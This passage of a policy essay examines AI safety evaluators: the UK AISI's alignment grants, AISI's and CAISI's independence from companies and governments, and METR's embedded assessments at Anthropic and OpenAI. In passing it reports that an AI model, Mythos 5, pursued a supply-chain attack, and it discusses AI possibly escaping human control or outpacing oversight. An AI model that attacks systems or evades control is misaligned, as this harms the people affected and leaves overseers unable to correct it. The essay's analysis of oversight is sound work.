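- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that give self-interested participants good incentives. They are also studying what changes when a designer can decide what an AI system remembers and what it forgets.
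- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With current optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will settle on. Theirs follows a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether this makes it possible to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

The awards date only from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the programme by its findings. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the fund at its launch with Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field and also Transformer's main funder. Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The British fund was worth about $20 million at its launch and $36 million by February, though its grants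 may run for more than a year, so the difference in annual funding could be smaller than these totals imply. Even so, AISI quickly became one of the main sources of money for alignment research outside the companies. The fund is still very small by the companies' standards. It would have covered little more than one day of Anthropic's operating expenses last year, which came to about $33 million a day.

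AISI then paused this funding, at least for a while. In February it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, and its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grant schemes.

AISI has given no public reason for the change. It may have lacked money. The first round awarded the entire £27 million, so a second would have needed new contributions, and the government did not announce its extra £120 million until October. Or it may have lacked staff time, because its alignment team offers the 60 projects continuing advice and the July testing incident had just created urgent work elsewhere in the institute. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Researchers who had planned around a summer deadline lost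 it at short notice, and it is hard for a university to build a research group on funding that may not return.

### What grants can buy

The best argument for grants is that they reach people the companies would probably never hire. AISI's call for applications invited researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before", and the winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. A Yale professor is unlikely to leave the university for an AI company, but may well spend part of a year on a problem AISI helped define. If alignment turns out to need an idea from another discipline, a fund like this is more likely to find it than a company's recruiters are.

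The usual objection to funding outside researchers is that they lack the equipment, but how much that matters depends on the project. Bergemann and Morris are doing theory and need little computing power. Silverstein and Ganguli have to test their optimiser on models large enough to give meaningful results. If a top AI chip rents for $3 an hour, an average grant would cover about 23 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries, while the largest company clusters have more than 100,000 chips.

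The Alignment Project tries to narrow the gap by providing cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. These credits normally let researchers use released models with their safeguards in place, but not access the weights. Researchers can therefore study how a model behaves but not change how it learns. This would be a greater disadvantage if AI systems came to do most alignment research. A grant-holder who finds a better way to train models also needs a company to adopt it.

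American politicians have the same worry about academic research in general. On the day it approved the CAISI bill, the House committee also voted 29–0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law. The resource has run as a pilot since 2024 and gives researchers and students computing power, data and tools. Obernolte, who sponsored both bills, feared that otherwise advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

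Cavanaugh and Camilleri object on different grounds. They call AISI's technical staff "its most critical asset" and want the institute to concentrate on work that only it can do, which they think excludes becoming a research funder. The Alignment Project illustrates their concern, since AISI had 101 shortlisted proposals to improve and about 100 technical staff. They would rather AISI develop a research agenda with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk science, and lend its technical teams to the work.

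Other public bodies have more money to give. DSIT's budget for the same four years includes £1.2 billion for ARIA, five times AISI's share, and £38.6 billion for UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. Both already support the Alignment Project. But lending teams to ARIA would also take up staff time, and a general funder would struggle to tell promising alignment proposals from fashionable ones without AISI's help. AISI should probably keep choosing and advising the projects, while a larger funder handles the contracts and payments and covers most of the cost. This would also protect alignment grants if an emergency arose in AISI's testing programme.

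## Independence from the companies and from governments

AI companies help to pay for AISI's grants, and ministers can change its priorities by announcement. Almost every evaluator depends on somebody, so neither fact makes AISI's findings unreliable. Four questions show where an evaluator's dependence lies: who pays for it, who appoints its leaders and directs its work, who can stop that work, and who controls what it publishes. The answers can differ a lot for a single organisation. A public institute with a secure budget can still suddenly lose a project if a company withdraws a model.

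Non-profit evaluators also belong in the comparison, because some now supply embedded assessors, who are outsiders working inside a company with almost as much access as its staff. METR's team at Anthropic is the main example so far.

| | AISI | CAISI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | British taxpayers, with company money in its largest grant programme | American taxpayers | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
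| Who appoints and directs | British ministers | The Commerce Department and, reportedly, the White House | METR |
| Who can cut off the work | The companies, British ministers and, in practice, the White House | The companies and the administration | Anthropic |
| Who controls publication | AISI, as part of the government | The administration | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

### Ties to the companies

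No AI company can order AISI to change a report, but AISI's staff might soften one unprompted because they will also want access to the company's next model. They could choose milder wording, report a fault only to the company, or spend their time on tests the company does not mind. Readers would see no sign of this. Financial auditors face a similar temptation, because the firms they audit pay their fees.

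AISI has been close to the companies from the start. The New York Times traced its origin to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later said that the companies should not mark their own homework, and he has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The official committee that vets such jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI industry as prime minister. He no longer has power over AISI, but the ministers and officials who deal with AI companies know that such jobs may be open to them later.

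AISI receives company money through the Alignment Project, and OpenAI gave about a fifth of the project's funds. That money pays outside researchers, so AISI's testers would keep their salaries if OpenAI stopped giving. It is more likely to affect relations between the two organisations, since AISI may be asking a company for a donation while looking for faults in that company's model. A fund might also become less willing to support research whose results would be expensive for its donors to act on. AISI could reduce both risks by keeping fundraising separate from its testing teams and publishing the terms of each donation.

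Staff are harder to separate from the companies. AISI has hired team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind because few other people know how frontier models work. Those recruits may still have friends at their old companies, and any AISI researcher might hope to work for an AI company later at several times the pay. Barring former staff from company jobs for a year or two would reduce that conflict of interest, but it would also make it harder to recruit people who plan to stay at the institute only briefly.

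Financial interests are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the original taskforce, sold his stake in Anthropic, so he would not profit from a decision that favoured the company. No conflict-of-interest rule could change whom he knew or what he believed about AI.

Matt Clifford's case is more difficult because he wanted to keep chairing ARIA, the public agency for high-risk research, while working for Anthropic. He had also once advised the prime minister on AI. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's new job at Anthropic, which she described as a global lobbying role. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), her letter, called the combination "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and how it would stop commercially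 valuable information from ARIA reaching the company. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions.

Recusal works well when conflicts are rare, but much of ARIA's research involves AI, as Onwurah pointed out, so Clifford would have to step aside often. A chair also influences an agency's general direction. ARIA does not test models for AISI, so the case does not directly affect AISI's test results, but ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

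Onwurah did not allege that Clifford had favoured Anthropic. A conflict of interest gives somebody a reason to judge unfairly, whether or not they act on it. Proving bias would require evidence from the judgements themselves, such as AISI dropping a finding after a company objected, or repeatedly judging a model more leniently than evaluators with no ties to its developer. Public bodies restrict conflicts without waiting for such proof because it is so hard to get.

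AISI's published work gives little sign that it protects the companies. AISI has reported safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is reassuring, although a fault shared by all the companies embarrasses no single one. Its October 2026 analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack is a stronger example because it concerned serious misbehaviour by one named company's model. AISI published it only weeks after missing the pre-release test of that model's successor, when it had good reason to want Anthropic's goodwill.

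The Mythos cyber test in April is weaker evidence of independence, because AISI's result agreed with what Anthropic was already telling the public. The test also suggests that an institute might be tempted to exaggerate alarming results, because they can bring it prestige. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters that the evaluation had made many other countries keen to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI's warning that its simulated network had no active defenders suggests that it did not exaggerate on that occasion.

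### CAISI and the White House

CAISI had three heads in 2026. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, as director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and his departure was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Nobody gave a reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has since also served as its acting director. An acting head with another full-time job is badly placed to resist political pressure, and any permanent successor will know that Burns was fired within days.

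The most serious report about CAISI's independence came from the Associated Press on 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said that the White House had become involved in the centre's chain of command and that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

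Critics told the news agency that officials might now alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said instead in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership. The claim rests on two unnamed people and describes an informal arrangement, but the White House did not deny it in its statement.

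There is better evidence that CAISI has stopped publishing. ABC News reported that the centre no longer released its research, and that Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. The White House arrangement may not be the cause, since the reports had stopped by August and the former officials described the arrangement as recent in November. Staff departures, the lack of a permanent director or a decision to classify more results could each explain the halt.

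Outsiders cannot now tell whether a model passed or failed CAISI's tests. The news agency contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. Secrecy about some AI tests is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon would be dangerous. CAISI could still publish which models it had tested, for what kinds of risk, and whether the company had fixed the faults. The American government had stopped telling the public what its tests found, and this mattered more in September, when the White House asked companies to let American agencies test new models before AISI did.

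OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the agency more money and backing. The company may sincerely want a capable federal tester, and more money would make CAISI better at its job. But CAISI has a small budget and no permanent head, so it might hesitate to offend one of its few powerful allies.

### AISI and British ministers

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the dangers of rapid progress. They said that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, or whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. Though they stressed that they were uncertain, they believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to oversee and control it. They also said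 current safety methods had "significant limitations" and saw no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and offered four principles for an international agreement:

- People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
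- Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Anyone in Britain can therefore read what the government's own experts think of the danger, while Americans have had no comparable document from CAISI since it stopped publishing. But the Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham himself had asked AISI to publish the letter, and the letter appeared on the afternoon he launched a policy it supported. The message did not surprise the industry either. According to the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that his intervention had also come from talks with the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there had become worried about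 the pace themselves. The episode shows that AISI's directors can tell a prime minister something alarming and that he may choose to make it public. It does not show whether they could publish a finding he wanted to keep quiet, such as a judgement that voluntary testing had failed.

AISI's legal position does not protect its independence from the government. It is a research organisation within a government department, and Peter Kyle changed its name and priorities in 2025 without needing a vote in Parliament. AISI has also had close ties to Downing Street. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Holding both roles can help test results reach the person who can act on them, but it also means that one person helps make the government's policy and assesses the risks on which that policy depends.

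A parliamentary committee has had trouble meeting AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had received no confirmation until September. AISI then offered a date during a recess, when the MPs would be away. AISI was dealing with its own testing incident that summer, which may explain the delay, but it managed to publish a report on the incident and could presumably have answered the committee too. It also had good reason to answer, because MPs are best placed to defend it against a minister who wants to interfere.

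Britain already has a model for protecting such a body. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, depends on the Treasury for money, but an act of Parliament guarantees its discretion over how it does the work, and its forecasts regularly embarrass chancellors. A similar law for AISI could give its director a fixed term and the right to publish without a minister's approval. AISI would then no longer depend on the goodwill of whoever was in office, though the law would not secure its access to models.

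### Outside evaluators who work inside the companies

Anthropic announced an arrangement with the evaluator METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

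METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic studying AI-assisted research, and their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on matters such as computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

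This access revealed uncertainty about the pace of Anthropic's research that no test of a finished model could have shown. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR then publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. AISI could hardly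 have checked such a claim from outside the company.

The public saw much less than METR did. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

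Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier METR review under worse terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. The company removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. However, they had worked only from the company's internal risk report, while the later team saw far more sensitive data. An evaluator who sees more confidential information will usually have more that it cannot publish, so deeper access may give the public a better-founded verdict but less evidence for it.

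Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues that this is a bad trade at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An evaluator therefore must rely heavily on judgement. Other researchers can challenge that judgement if the evidence is public, but they have to trust the evaluator if it is secret, which makes the evaluator's independence much more important.

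In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR has too little independence from Anthropic. He thinks it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. He wrote in September, before METR publicly disputed Anthropic's threshold, and that dispute is some evidence against the charge that friendship makes METR timid. His point about authority still stands. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

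OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if a warning appeared only after the model was on sale. Because of the agreed scope, even an assessor with complete freedom to publish may be unable to investigate what worries it most. METR works with both companies and can compare them, but it would lose a large part of its most valuable access if it quarrelled with either.

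### Why several evaluators are safer than one

Anyone who wanted to suppress a finding would have to succeed in several places at once, because the people who could silence one of these evaluators mostly have no power over the others. Anthropic can end METR's access but has no say in who runs AISI, and British ministers can redirect AISI but not METR. When the White House came between AISI and the American companies in September, METR's team kept working inside Anthropic.

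The evaluators also have access to different information. AISI and CAISI can draw on secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and METR has seen internal company data that AISI has not. Where their work overlaps, the public can see which findings need closer scrutiny by checking where the evaluators disagree, provided that each of them publishes.

Having more evaluators will not help much if they all share a weakness. They all need a company's permission to see an unreleased model, and they recruit from a small circle of specialists who may have the same blind spots. A company that can choose among several evaluators could also give the best access to the one it expects to be most lenient. To make that harder, companies could list publicly every outside evaluation they agree to, with its scope and the rules on publication.

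AISI and CAISI could also copy METR's practice on redactions. They would state in each report whether a company or a government had removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on the removed material, so readers could tell whether a result had been censored. This would need no new law and almost no money.
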